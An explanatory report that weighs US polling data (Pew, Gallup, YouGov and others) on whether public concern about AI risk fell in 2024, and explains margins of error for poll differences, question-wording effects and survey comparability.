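# Polling evidence on whether public concern about AI risk fell in 2024

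## The claim that concern fell, and the surveys that can test it

Public concern about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) drew wide notice in 2023, when warnings about the technology spread from specialists to the daily news. OpenAI had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, at the end of 2022, and by early February it had more than 100 million users. In March, a week after OpenAI released a stronger model called GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be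 a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most advanced systems. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number of signatories at more than 350.

By the end of 2024 many observers thought the alarm had passed. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and sharp critic of AI-risk campaigners, wrote in Techdirt's *2024* (2024) that "AI panic reached a peak and then fell down". OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* opens with TechCrunch's account that the industry had drowned out the warnings with a practical and prosperous picture of its products. Silly errors also helped make grand talk about AI look like hype. In February, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) pointed to Google's Gemini,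 which had drawn a white founding father as Black. ABC News' *In 2024, artificial intelligence was all about putting AI tools to work* contrasted the wonder of 2023 with a year of trying to get something useful out of the technology at an affordable price. Some commentators also thought that progress in AI was slowing. From the New World's *Progressive “Groups”, AI, and Diminishing Returns*, a post in a partisan newsletter, described opinion turning within a week of a Bloomberg report that leading companies had failed to get the gains they wanted from larger models.

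### The fatigue hypothesis

Most of this describes a mood among journalists, lawmakers and people who follow AI closely. Weiss-Blatt's evidence came largely from legislation: the California governor's veto of SB-1047, an AI safety bill, and second thoughts in Europe about the AI Act. One reader replied under the article, "It did? If anything, it's higher than it was." Neither cited a survey, and the veto is weak evidence of what the average American thinks.

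The fatigue hypothesis is the claim that tiredness with AI hype and a sense of stalled progress lowered public concern about AI risk in 2024. It runs together three claims that could each be true or false without the others:

1. Attention to AI danger fell.
2. People came to think that AI progress had slowed.
3. Concern about AI risk fell as a result.

If attention fell, counts of news stories and searches should have fallen too. The closest measure in a poll is how much respondents say they have recently read or heard about AI, and a smaller share should have answered "a lot" in 2024 than in 2023.

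If people thought progress had slowed, fewer respondents should have said AI was developing too fast, and their estimates of when machines will match human abilities should have moved later. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) presents a repeated US survey by the Sentience Institute, a research nonprofit, which asked respondents how many years away they thought human-level AI and superintelligence were.

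When most people say the public stopped worrying about AI, they mean that concern fell. If it did, surveys should show that people were less troubled by AI in 2024 than in 2023. The words "as a result" add the claim that a sense of stalled progress caused the fall. In that case, concern should have fallen most for dangers that depend on far more capable systems, especially extinction, and only slightly for dangers like deepfakes, which the systems of 2024 could already produce. The fall should also have been largest among people who believed progress had stalled, and it should have reversed once new systems suggested that progress had not stalled. Concern might instead have dropped for an unrelated reason, such as people starting to use chatbots and finding them harmless. Surveys would then show the predicted drop even though the hypothesis was wrong about its cause.

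### Concern, worry, salience and attention

Much of the dispute comes from using one word for several things. Here, "concern" means how troubled people say they are when a pollster asks about AI or a named AI outcome. "Worry" means how much people say AI troubles them in daily life, in reply to a separate question. The two answers can differ, just as a tenant might say she is very concerned about a fire at home but hardly troubled by the thought of it from day to day.

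If the same tenant is asked to name the biggest problems in her life, without being given a list, she mentions the rent and her son's school but not fire. Fire has low salience for her, meaning that it doesn't readily come to mind unprompted and weighs little against other issues. Attention is separate, and can be measured without asking anyone's opinion. After a warehouse burns down, for example, one can count the fire stories that the local paper runs for two weeks and the jump in searches for smoke alarms. The tenant's answer to the first question need not change when the stories stop.

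A drop in headlines about AI shows that attention fell, and a finding that few voters mention AI shows that its salience is low, but neither shows whether concern about AI risk fell.

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what people think about AI from how they feel about it and what they do. Across the 189 public opinion studies it examines, 88% of the questions were about thinking, 7% about behaviour and only 4% about feeling. Worry in daily life belongs to that 4%, which makes the question about it from Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, more valuable than its low profile suggests. Concern does not fit neatly under either thinking or feeling. A respondent may say "very concerned" about human extinction because it seems likely, or because it would be terrible even if unlikely, and may feel little in either case.

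### How a repeated survey works

A wave is one round of a repeated survey, and a series is two or more waves in which the same pollster asks the same question.

A single poll taken in 2024 cannot show that concern fell, because measuring a change requires at least two readings. If a poll had found four in ten Americans concerned about some outcome, that share could have fallen from five in ten the year before, risen from three in ten, or stayed the same.

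When a survey has no earlier figure, borrowing one from another pollster usually makes the comparison worse. In a May 2023 press release, the Center for AI Safety cited a recent poll in which a clear majority of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. That spring, the polling company YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth (the extinction question, for short), and far fewer expressed concern. Comparing the first figure with a YouGov figure from 2024 would show a collapse in public concern, but most of it would come from the change of question. Answer options matter as much as the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one, which shrinks the groups on either side.

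To show a change in concern, surveys need comparable respondents as well as identical wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records two earlier uses of the extinction statement's exact sentence as a survey question. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that commissions polls, had YouGov put it to 1,001 US voters in July 2023, and a student association put it to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Comparing the two results would mostly show how Harvard students differ from voters, even though the dates look ideal for testing the fatigue hypothesis.

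How a pollster recruits respondents also affects what a series can show. Pew Research Center and Gallup use probability panels, which are standing groups of people recruited by random sampling, mostly through letters to randomly chosen home addresses. Every adult has a known chance of being invited, which justifies generalizing from the panel to the country. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, whose members signed up themselves. To compensate, it has used sample matching, in which it draws a random sample of people from a large Census Bureau survey and then looks for panel members who resemble them.

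Matching cannot correct for every difference between volunteers and other people. Roser excludes opt-in polls, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its probability panel the same question, 3% agreed. Roser's rule would exclude most research on AI opinion, since Dreksler and colleagues found probability samples in only 18% of the studies for which they had sampling information.

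The rule is sensible for Roser's question of how many Americans take a negative view of AI, but it is probably too strict for a question about change. If the people who join online panels are always five points more anxious about AI than the country at large, the error is the same in both waves and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. An error that grows or shrinks between waves would distort the measured change. This could happen if the company recruited a different sort of member or if more respondents clicked carelessly, and outsiders can seldom check for it. An opt-in series is therefore usable evidence on whether concern moved, but it should be trusted somewhat less than a probability series of the same length.

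Both kinds of pollster then weight the answers, counting some more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population. If adults under 30 make up a fifth of the country but a tenth of the sample, each of their answers counts double. Pollsters differ in which characteristics they weight by. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, used gender, race, education, age and vote in the 2024 presidential election, and also took account of whether respondents had passed attention checks. The characteristics can also change between waves of a single series. YouGov weighted by 2020 presidential vote in the April 2023 wave and by 2024 vote in the June 2025 wave (YouGov, 2025).

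The margin of error is the range around a poll figure that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. It is normally given at 95% confidence, which means that if a pollster drew many new samples, about 95 in every 100 of those ranges would contain the figure for the whole population. Pew's June 2026 wave had 3,488 respondents and a margin of 1.8 percentage points either way, while YouGov's June 2025 wave had 1,112 respondents and a margin of about 4. These margins apply to single readings, and the difference between two readings is less certain than either one. They also don't cover errors from a misleading question or an unusual panel, which can be much larger than the margin. For an opt-in panel, the margin also assumes that weighting has made the volunteers behave like a random sample.

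### The main series

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that long, comparable runs of AI polling are rare. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues wrote that they knew of no longitudinal tracker of AI attitudes in the United States. That was a slight overstatement, since Pew had by then asked one question four times. But the United States had nothing like the German project MeMo:KI, which surveyed a thousand people a month between 2020 and 2024, or the fortnightly AI questions of Britain's Office for National Statistics. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes an attempt to fill the gap with daily measurement, following weekly surveys from 2020 through 2022. The surveys measure support for AI development, though, and people can support the technology and still be concerned about it.

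Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists one wave in the summer of 2023 and one in August 2024, so the surveys would have missed a dip that came and went between them. It also records two changes of method. The 2021 wave used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained the term first, and Pew began adding some telephone interviews to its online surveys after June 2024, between the 2023 and 2024 waves. Neither change looks serious enough to prevent comparison between waves. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) draws on a question that Gallup and Bentley University have asked every year since 2023, and it also has only one reading for 2024.

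YouGov's extinction question has more waves, but at less regular intervals and with very unequal samples. YouGov (2023) put it to 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, after the pause letter but before the extinction statement. The 20 November wave, also from YouGov (2023), had 1,989 respondents, and a late 2024 wave reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* had 1,110. Another YouGov poll in April 2023 skipped anyone who had called extinction by AI impossible, so it works better as a check on the question than as a wave of the series. YouGov was still using the question in 2026 (*Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). In Britain, YouGov has a separate question about the top threats to human survival, which it had been tracking for six years by 2023, according to its *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023).

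| Pollster | Question in brief | Type of panel | Dates of waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more excited, more concerned, or equally both? | Probability | Nov 2021, Dec 2022, Jul–Aug 2023, Aug 2024, Jun 2025, Jun 2026 |
| Gallup, with Bentley University | Does AI do more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts? | Probability | Yearly, 2023 to 2026 |
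| YouGov | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | Opt-in | Include Apr and Nov 2023, Nov–Dec 2024, Mar and Jun 2025, 2026 |
| YouGov | Workers only: are you concerned that AI will cost you your job or some of your hours? | Opt-in | Include Jul 2023, Mar and Aug 2024, Jun 2025 |
| YouGov, in Our World in Data | Workers only: how worried are you that your work could be automated in your lifetime? | Opt-in | Twice a year, Jan 2021 to Jan 2026 |
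| Rethink Priorities | How much does AI worry you in daily life? | Opt-in | From 2023 |
| AIPI | Various, among them agreement with the extinction statement | Web panels of voters | Polls from Jul 2023 |
| Sentience Institute, in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* | Various, among them the threat people see in AI and the years until human-level AI | Nationally representative US sample | 2021, twice in 2023 |
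| YouGov, Britain | Is AI among the top threats to human survival? | Opt-in | Six years of tracking by 2023 |

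## How to tell a real change from noise

Most of these series have only one or two readings from 2024, so the claim that concern fell often rests on the gap between two percentages. Two polls rarely give the same figure even when nobody has changed their mind, because each poll samples different people. An analyst therefore has to work out how large a gap chance alone could produce, and check that both polls used the same question and sampled the same population.

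### The smallest detectable change

The standard error of a percentage is the typical distance between a poll's figure and the true figure that comes from chance in the choice of respondents. In a simple random sample it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer, written as a proportion, and n is the number of respondents. For the gap between two separate polls, Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, combines the two standard errors like this:

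Standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Multiplying the standard error of the difference between two polls by 1.96 gives the margin of error on that difference at 95% confidence. If opinion had not moved, chance would produce a gap wider than that margin only about one time in 20. Pollsters call such a gap statistically significant.

Weighting adds error, so calculating a standard error from the number of respondents alone makes most polls look more precise than they are. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) polled 1,073 adult citizens in mid-March of that year, and the most heavily weighted respondent counted more than six times as much as the average one. A few people with large weights can shift the totals, so the poll is only about as precise as a simple random sample of a little over 600. The simple formula gives a margin of error of 3.0 points, while YouGov published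 3.9. The results file has enough detail to check the published figure. The standard deviation of the weights is 0.855, and squaring it and adding one gives 1.73, which statisticians call the design effect. Multiplying 3.0 by the square root of 1.73 gives 3.9.

An easier method is to divide the published margin of error by 1.96. This gives a standard error that accounts for weighting, but only if the pollster included weighting in the margin. YouGov says in its files that it did. If a pollster left it out, users can add a design effect with *MoE Machine*, an online calculator from the polling firm Langer Research.

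For two polls with margins of 4 points each, the steps are:

1. Divide each margin by 1.96, which gives a standard error of 2.04 points for each poll.
2. Square both standard errors and add them, which gives 8.33.
3. Take the square root, which gives 2.89 points.
4. Multiply by 1.96, which gives 5.7 points.

The two readings must therefore differ by about 5.7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Combining the margins of error directly, as √(4² + 4²), gives the same answer because the 1.96 cancels out. When the two margins are equal, the gap needed is about 1.41 times either one.

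Some readers of polls treat any change larger than a single poll's margin of error as real, which is too lenient. Franklin gives the example of President George W. Bush's approval rating, which went from 36% to 32% between two polls in early 2007. The 4-point drop exceeded each poll's margin of 3.1 points but was just short of the 4.15 points needed to treat the change as real. Other readers wait until the two polls' margin-of-error ranges no longer overlap, which is too strict. With margins of 4 points, that would take a gap of 8.

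Larger polls can detect smaller changes. Pew Research Center's June 2026 poll had a margin of error of 1.8 points, and a change between two polls of that size needs to be only about 2.5 points to be distinguishable from noise. Pew publishes whole percentages, so in practice the threshold is 3 points.

The table gives this threshold, the smallest detectable change, for several margins of error. The last column shows how large a true change must be for two polls to detect it 80% of the time.

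| Margin of each poll | Gap needed, shares near 50% | Gap needed, shares near 15% | True change detected four times in five, shares near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 points | 2.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 3 points | 4.2 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| 4 points | 5.7 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| 5.7 points | 8.1 | 5.8 | 11.5 |

The table has a 15% column because a published margin of error normally assumes an evenly split answer, and the error shrinks as a share moves away from 50%. The column is useful for answers such as "very concerned", which usually only a small minority choose.

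Other adjustments raise the threshold. Pollsters sometimes ask a question of only part of the sample. Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 11,201 people that summer but asked each half a different set of questions about where AI helps or hurts, so the margin for those questions is about 1.4 times the margin for the full sample. Margins for subgroups are even larger. Two of YouGov's March 2024 polls each had only about 150 respondents under 30, so a change in that age group would have to reach roughly 15 points to stand out from noise. A net score, such as the percentage negative minus the percentage positive, can have nearly twice the margin of either percentage.

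Rounding can add as much as another percentage point of error. In the mid-March poll, 16% of respondents expected AI's effects on their own lives to be somewhat negative and 12% expected them to be very negative, for a sum of 28%. YouGov reported the total as 27%, presumably because it added the figures before rounding them.

### Missed changes and false alarms

Suppose that concern is at 43% in one poll and 40% in the next, with margins of error of 4 points each. The drop is well within the 5.7-point margin of error for the change, so the true change could be anything from a fall of almost 9 points to a rise of almost 3. A reporter might write that concern held steady, but the polls don't show that. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election polls* makes the same point about a candidate whose lead grows from 5 points to 8. Those two polls are consistent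 with both a 5-point decline in the lead and an 11-point increase, so they cannot establish that the race stayed still.

Small polls miss most small changes. If concern really fell by 3 points, two polls with 4-point margins of error would show a statistically significant change only about 18% of the time, compared with about 64% for two surveys the size of Pew's. Finding no change between two Pew surveys is therefore decent evidence against a fall of 4 or 5 points, but finding none between two ordinary YouGov polls is hardly evidence against one.

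Pew notes that gradual movement across several polls can be evidence of a real trend even if each change is within the margin of error. For example, three successive 2-point falls add up to 6 points, which exceeds the threshold for a significant change between two polls with 4-point margins.

The opposite error is to see a change where none occurred. When opinion has not moved, a test at 95% confidence gives a false alarm about one time in 20, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of questions. With four unrelated questions it is about 19%, the figure Fortune (2018) gave for a simple poll of that length, and with 20 it is 64%. Answers to questions about AI tend to move together, which changes the chance of at least one false alarm, but on average one test in 20 still gives one.

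The public sees only the results someone chose to report. An analyst who compares answers to 20 questions about AI between 2023 and 2024 and reports the biggest drop will usually find one that seems worth reporting, even if opinion did not change. One remedy is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of questions tested. For 20 questions, this raises the gap needed for significance between two polls with 4-point margins of error from 5.7 to about 8.7 points. A simpler safeguard is to pick the question before looking at the results, and to wait for another wave or another pollster to confirm anything surprising.

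All of this concerns sampling error, but a poll's total error is larger. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error than commonly reported?* cites a study of 4,221 late-campaign polls that put the historical margin at 6 to 7 points, about twice the usual figure. That wider margin is a reasonable caution when comparing polls from two different firms, but it is probably too wide for comparisons within a single series, where much of the extra error cancels out.

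### Whether two polls are comparable

Biases cancel out between waves only if the pollster keeps its methods the same. The obvious thing to check is the wording, including anything respondents hear just before the question. In its 2023 wave, Pew first told everyone that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognizing speech or pictures. That description is fairly tame, and anyone comparing the wave with another should check whether respondents got the same introduction both times.

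Answer options need the same care, especially the middle and "don't know" options. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British government survey in which 28% thought AI had more risks than benefits, 14% thought the reverse, and 43%, the largest group, thought risks and benefits were equal. Dropping the "equal" option in a later wave would inflate both of the other shares. The order of the options can matter too, so Pew varies whether respondents see "more excited" or "more concerned" first and always puts the "equally" option last.

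Interview mode can also change which answers people can give. Pew Research Center (2026) added a telephone version of its online question after June 2024. Telephone interviewers accept "don't know" but don't read it out as an option, while people online can only leave the question blank.

YouGov's poll of 14–18 March 2024 shows that answers can shift with how a question is presented. Respondents first rated the overall effects of the internet, the smartphone and AI on society in a grid, where 26% rated AI positively and 36% negatively. A few questions later, the same people were asked whether AI's effects on society "will be" positive or negative, and 27% chose a positive answer and 42% a negative one. Because the sample was the same, sampling error cannot explain the 6-point increase in negative answers. The future tense may have prompted more negative answers. Between the two questions,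 respondents had also picked words for their feelings about AI from a list that included "concerned" and "scared", which could have had the same effect.

YouGov's article on the poll compared the 42% with 35% from June 2023 and presented the difference as a rise in negative views. With margins of error of about 4 points, a 7-point gap is statistically significant. But the 2023 question asked about the effects of several technologies, so the poll's grid question, which gave 36%, is the closer match. On that comparison, negative views rose by 1 point, well within the margin of error. The larger rise probably came from the change of question.

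Differences in population and recruitment can also look like a change in opinion. YouGov's March 2024 polls covered adult citizens, whereas Pew surveys all adults living in the United States. The effect of such a difference is usually modest. If non-citizens were a tenth of adults and 20 points less concerned than citizens, leaving them out would raise the total by 2 points. But that is most of the change needed for statistical significance between two Pew waves. Switching from one panel to another could distort the comparison more.

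### Three YouGov polls from one week

In three separate polls between 14 and 21 March 2024, YouGov asked whether AI's effects on society would be positive or negative. One was the poll already described, and the others were YouGov's *AI and Employment* (2024) and YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). All three used the same wording, answer options, panel and target population. Public opinion is unlikely to have moved much within a week, so the differences between the three results are a fair measure of the noise in YouGov's polling.

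| Interview dates | Respondents | Margin | Positive | Neither | Negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–18 March | 1,073 | 3.9 | 27% | 19% | 42% | 13% |
| 15–18 March | 1,066 | 4.3 | 32% | 15% | 47% | 7% |
| 18–21 March | 1,145 | 3.8 | 29% | 18% | 44% | 9% |

Positive answers ranged from 27% to 32% and negative answers from 42% to 47%. If the polls with the lowest and highest figures had been a year apart, a journalist could have reported a 5-point rise in either enthusiasm or alarm about AI. Neither difference is statistically significant. A significant difference would need to be about 5.3 points for the positive answers and 5.8 for the negative ones.

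One difference between the polls is too big to be chance. "Not sure" fell from 13% in the 14–18 March poll to 7% in the 15–18 March poll, and for shares that small, a gap of about 3.4 points would have been enough. The polls differed mostly in how willing people were to take a side. The extra people who did so split evenly, so negative answers led positive ones by 15 points in all three polls. The exact match is partly luck, since the margin of error on each lead is more than 6 points.

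Question order may be the reason, because the question came sixth among the published items in the 14–18 March poll, after several others about AI, but first in the other two. That poll's sample may also have contained more hesitant people, since 20% were unsure how often they used AI tools, compared with 15% and 14% in the other polls. The published results are not enough to tell which explanation is right. In either case, an analyst who followed only the negative share would have mistaken a drop in "not sure" for a rise in pessimism.

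For YouGov's other AI questions, including its repeated question about extinction, this suggests treating a change of up to about 5 points between two ordinary polls as noise unless later polls confirm it.

### How wording can swamp everything else

Changing the question can shift a poll result by much more than five points. In January 2023, the Monmouth University Poll (2023) found that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm to society. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss (2023) put the figure at 48% in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a survey for Rethink Priorities designed to ask much the same question.

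| | Monmouth, 26–30 January 2023 | Rethink Priorities, 14 April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| More good than harm | 9% | 48% |
| Equal good and harm | 46% | 19% |
| More harm than good | 41% | 31% |
| Don't know or no opinion | 3% | 2% |
| Respondents | 805, random sample | 2,444, opt-in panel |
| Interview mode | Telephone | Online |

Monmouth's interviewers first described AI as the ability of machines to carry out thought processes similar to those of humans, "sometimes referred to as computers being able to think for themselves". They then asked what would happen "if computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence". That phrasing makes AI sound like a future technology, and a respondent could easily answer without thinking of ChatGPT or a phone's voice assistant. Elsey and Moss suspected that the phrase about machines thinking for themselves made people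 imagine something hostile.

The answer options also differed. Monmouth offered only more good, more harm or about equal amounts. Rethink Priorities offered degrees of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way could say so instead of choosing the middle answer. The extra options probably explain part of the drop in "equal" answers from 46% to 19%, but they can't explain all the differences between the surveys. Even if all 27 points had gone to "more good", Monmouth's 9% would have risen only to 36%. The share expecting more harm was also 10 points lower in the Rethink Priorities survey, which the extra options alone don't obviously explain.

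Sampling error can't explain a gap of 39 points, even with Monmouth's wide margin of error of 5.7 points. Events are also unlikely to explain it. GPT-4 and the pause letter both came out between the two surveys, and the letter at least should have made people more fearful.

Differences between the respondents are harder to rule out as a cause of the gap. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and set no quotas for age, sex or anything else. It then used a statistical model to estimate how the whole adult population would have answered. Both surveys also asked, in very similar words, whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth found 55% in favour and Rethink Priorities 70%. A 15-point gap on such similar questions suggests that differences in respondents, interview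 mode and date may account for a good part of the 39-point gap. Question wording and answer options are the most likely source of the rest, but nobody can divide the gap exactly, because the surveys differed in all these ways at once.

Monmouth's earlier results support repeating a question word for word. When it asked the good-or-harm question in April 2015, 11% expected more good, 42% more harm and 43% equal amounts. With the same wording in January 2023, each figure was within 3 points of its 2015 level, although the share who had heard a lot about recent AI developments had nearly tripled, from 12% to 35%. By contrast, a different survey 11 weeks later gave a far more optimistic result.

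### A checklist for each series

1. Confirm that the question, its introduction, the answer options and its place in the questionnaire are the same in both waves. If they are not, treat the readings as two separate polls.
2. Check for changes in interview mode, population or panel, and ask whether they could produce a gap of the size observed.
3. Take the figures from the results file and look at every answer, including "neither", "equal" and "not sure".
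4. Compare the gap with the square root of the sum of the squared margins. For shares near half, that is about 5.7 points for two ordinary YouGov polls and 2.5 for two Pew waves like that of June 2026. Subgroups and net scores need more.
5. If the gap is too small, give the range of changes that the polls leave open instead of reporting that nothing changed.
6. Count how many questions the analyst could have picked from, and look for the same movement in a later wave or another pollster's series.

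## Pew and Gallup: general concern held steady while perceived harm fell

Of the main American series, only Pew's and Gallup's come from probability panels, and their results for 2024 differ. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI was almost the same in August 2024 as a year earlier. In Gallup's, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell by 9 points between the spring of 2023 and the spring of 2024. People can therefore accurately cite Gallup to argue that the public calmed down, or Pew to argue that it didn't.

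### Pew's measure of concern

Pew Research Center (2026) lists how people in all six waves said the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel, in percentages:

| Interview dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 Nov 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 12–18 Dec 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 31 Jul–6 Aug 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
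| 12–18 Aug 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 9–15 Jun 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 22–28 Jun 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

The only big change came between December 2022 and August 2023, when concern rose by 14 points. Every reading since then has been between 50% and 52%. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) shows that during the rise, concern went from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot about AI, and rose by 19 points, to 58%, among those who had heard a little. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, describe Americans as growing more worried over the years. That is true if one starts in 2021, but for the public as a whole the increase was over by August 2023.

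The relevant comparison for the fatigue hypothesis is between 2023 and 2024, when concern in Pew's surveys went from 52% (11,201 respondents) to 51% (5,410 respondents). *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin of error of 1.6 points for the 2024 wave. Using 1.6 points for both waves is cautious, because the 2023 wave had about twice as many respondents and its margin was almost certainly smaller. The margin on the change is then 2.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 1.3. Rounding could extend the interval by up to a point at either end, but it would still exclude a fall of 5 points, and a fall of 9 points like Gallup's would be far outside it.

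The true interval is probably narrower, because this calculation assumes two separate samples. Pew draws on a standing panel, so many of the 2024 respondents had probably answered in 2023 too. When the same people answer twice, much of the sampling error is the same in both waves and cancels when one result is subtracted from the other.

Pew's probability panel could still misstate the level of concern, because most of the people Pew originally approached never joined it or have since left. McClain and colleagues report that 91% of the panel members invited in August 2024 completed the survey, but the cumulative response rate, which counts those earlier losses, was 3%. An error that stayed constant over time would not distort the trend, however.

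None of Pew's changes in method looks capable of hiding a large fall in concern. The 2021 wave used different wording, but this probably mattered little, since the current wording gave almost the same result in December 2022 (38%, compared with 37% in 2021). In any case, the change in wording can't affect a comparison between 2023 and 2024.

Telephone interviews are a more serious possibility, because Pew introduced them between the 2023 and 2024 waves. Pew had previously given tablets and data plans to panel members without home internet, so adding the telephone mostly changed how some people answered and probably had less effect on who took part. Most respondents still answered online. If one respondent in 20 switched to the telephone, and talking to an interviewer made those people 20 points more likely to choose "more concerned than excited", the total would rise by one point, which could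 hide a small fall but not a large one.

Pew also changed its weighting, but later. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) lists presidential vote among the characteristics used to weight the June 2025 wave, whereas the 2024 wave used party affiliation and voter registration. This matters mainly for comparisons of 2025 with earlier years.

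The same surveys found that the share of adults who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 47% in 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2025). The 7-point rise in 2024 is evidence against the fatigue hypothesis, which predicts that attention to AI fell that year. The evidence is limited because Pew asks how much people have heard about AI without specifying a period, so the share could keep rising even in a year when newspapers halved their coverage.

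### What the flat total hides

A steady total can conceal groups moving in opposite directions. McClain and Park give the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited in every wave:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
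| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Between 2023 and 2024, concern fell by 1 to 3 points in each of the four age groups. No single fall is statistically significant, since the margin of error in the 2024 wave was 4.1 points for adults under 30 and between 2.6 and 3.1 for the older groups. But all four groups moved in the same direction, and their average fall, weighted by group size, was about 2 points. The unrounded fall in the total may therefore have been closer to 2 points than to 1. Pew's figures are about as consistent with a slight fall in concern in 2024 as with no change.

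The age groups diverged after 2024. By June 2026, concern among adults under 30 had risen from 39% to 55%, while the share of them who were more excited than concerned had fallen from 19% to 11%. McClain and Park rightly make this their main finding, but they pay much less attention to people aged 50 to 64, whose concern fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. That 12-point fall is more than twice what chance could easily produce in a group of that size. This group was among the most concerned in 2023 and was the least concerned of the four age groups by 2026.

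Republicans and Democrats also crossed in their level of concern, although the crossing is harder to date. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, put concern in June 2025 at 50% among Republicans and 51% among Democrats, counting independents who lean towards a party. Concern among Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, then by another 5 points. Among Republicans it had fallen 9 points since 2023, from 59% according to Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* (2025). The 13-point gap had closed in under two years, while the national figure fell only from 52% to 50%.

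This comparison does not include a figure for August 2024, so it does not show how far Republican concern had fallen by then. At a steady pace, Republicans would have lost about 5 of the 9 points, but the pace may not have been steady, and a presidential election came in between. Concern among all adults had dropped by only a point or two by August 2024, so a large Republican fall before then would have needed a Democratic rise nearly as large to offset it. Some Republicans may well have lost their concern about AI during 2024, but if so, Democrats were becoming more concerned at the same time, which does not fit a general loss of interest.

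### Gallup's measure of harm

Besides its question on harm and good, the survey by Gallup and Bentley University asks what AI will do to the number of jobs in the United States over the next 10 years, and how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The results, in percentages, are:

| Wave | More harm than good | Equal amounts | More good than harm | AI will reduce US jobs | Trust businesses "some" or "a lot" |
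|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 May 2023 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 75 | 21 |
| 29 Apr–6 May 2024 | 31 | 56 | 13 | 75 | 23 |
| 5–12 May 2025 | 31 | 57 | 12 | 73 | 31 |
| 2026 | 39 | 52 | 9 | 79 | 27 |

The starting figure of 40% comes from a survey of 5,458 adults, described in Marken and Nicola's *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* (2023). A year later, Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported a share of 31% among 5,835 adults.

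Gallup (2024) reports margins of error of 1.8 points for the 2023 wave and 2.1 points for the 2024 wave. The combined margin on the change is 2.8 points, so the true fall was very probably between about 6 and 12 points. The drop is also about twice the 4.3 points needed for statistical significance if it were chosen as the largest of 20 changes. Gallup (2025) again put the share at 31% in the next wave, which had 3,007 respondents.

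The fall in perceived harm was almost certainly real, since chance and changes of method both explain it poorly. Gallup used the same web panel in both years and ran the survey at almost the same time of year. The survey is mostly about business, but a friendlier mood towards companies probably didn't affect the answers on AI, because 63% of respondents credited businesses with a positive effect on people's lives in both 2023 and 2024.

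Adults over 30 accounted for most of the decline in perceived harm. The share who saw more harm than good from AI fell from 47% to 34% among those aged 45 to 59, and by at least 7 points in each of the other groups over 30. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 27%. Since under-30s are roughly a fifth of all adults, the share among everyone else must have fallen by 10 or 11 points on average.

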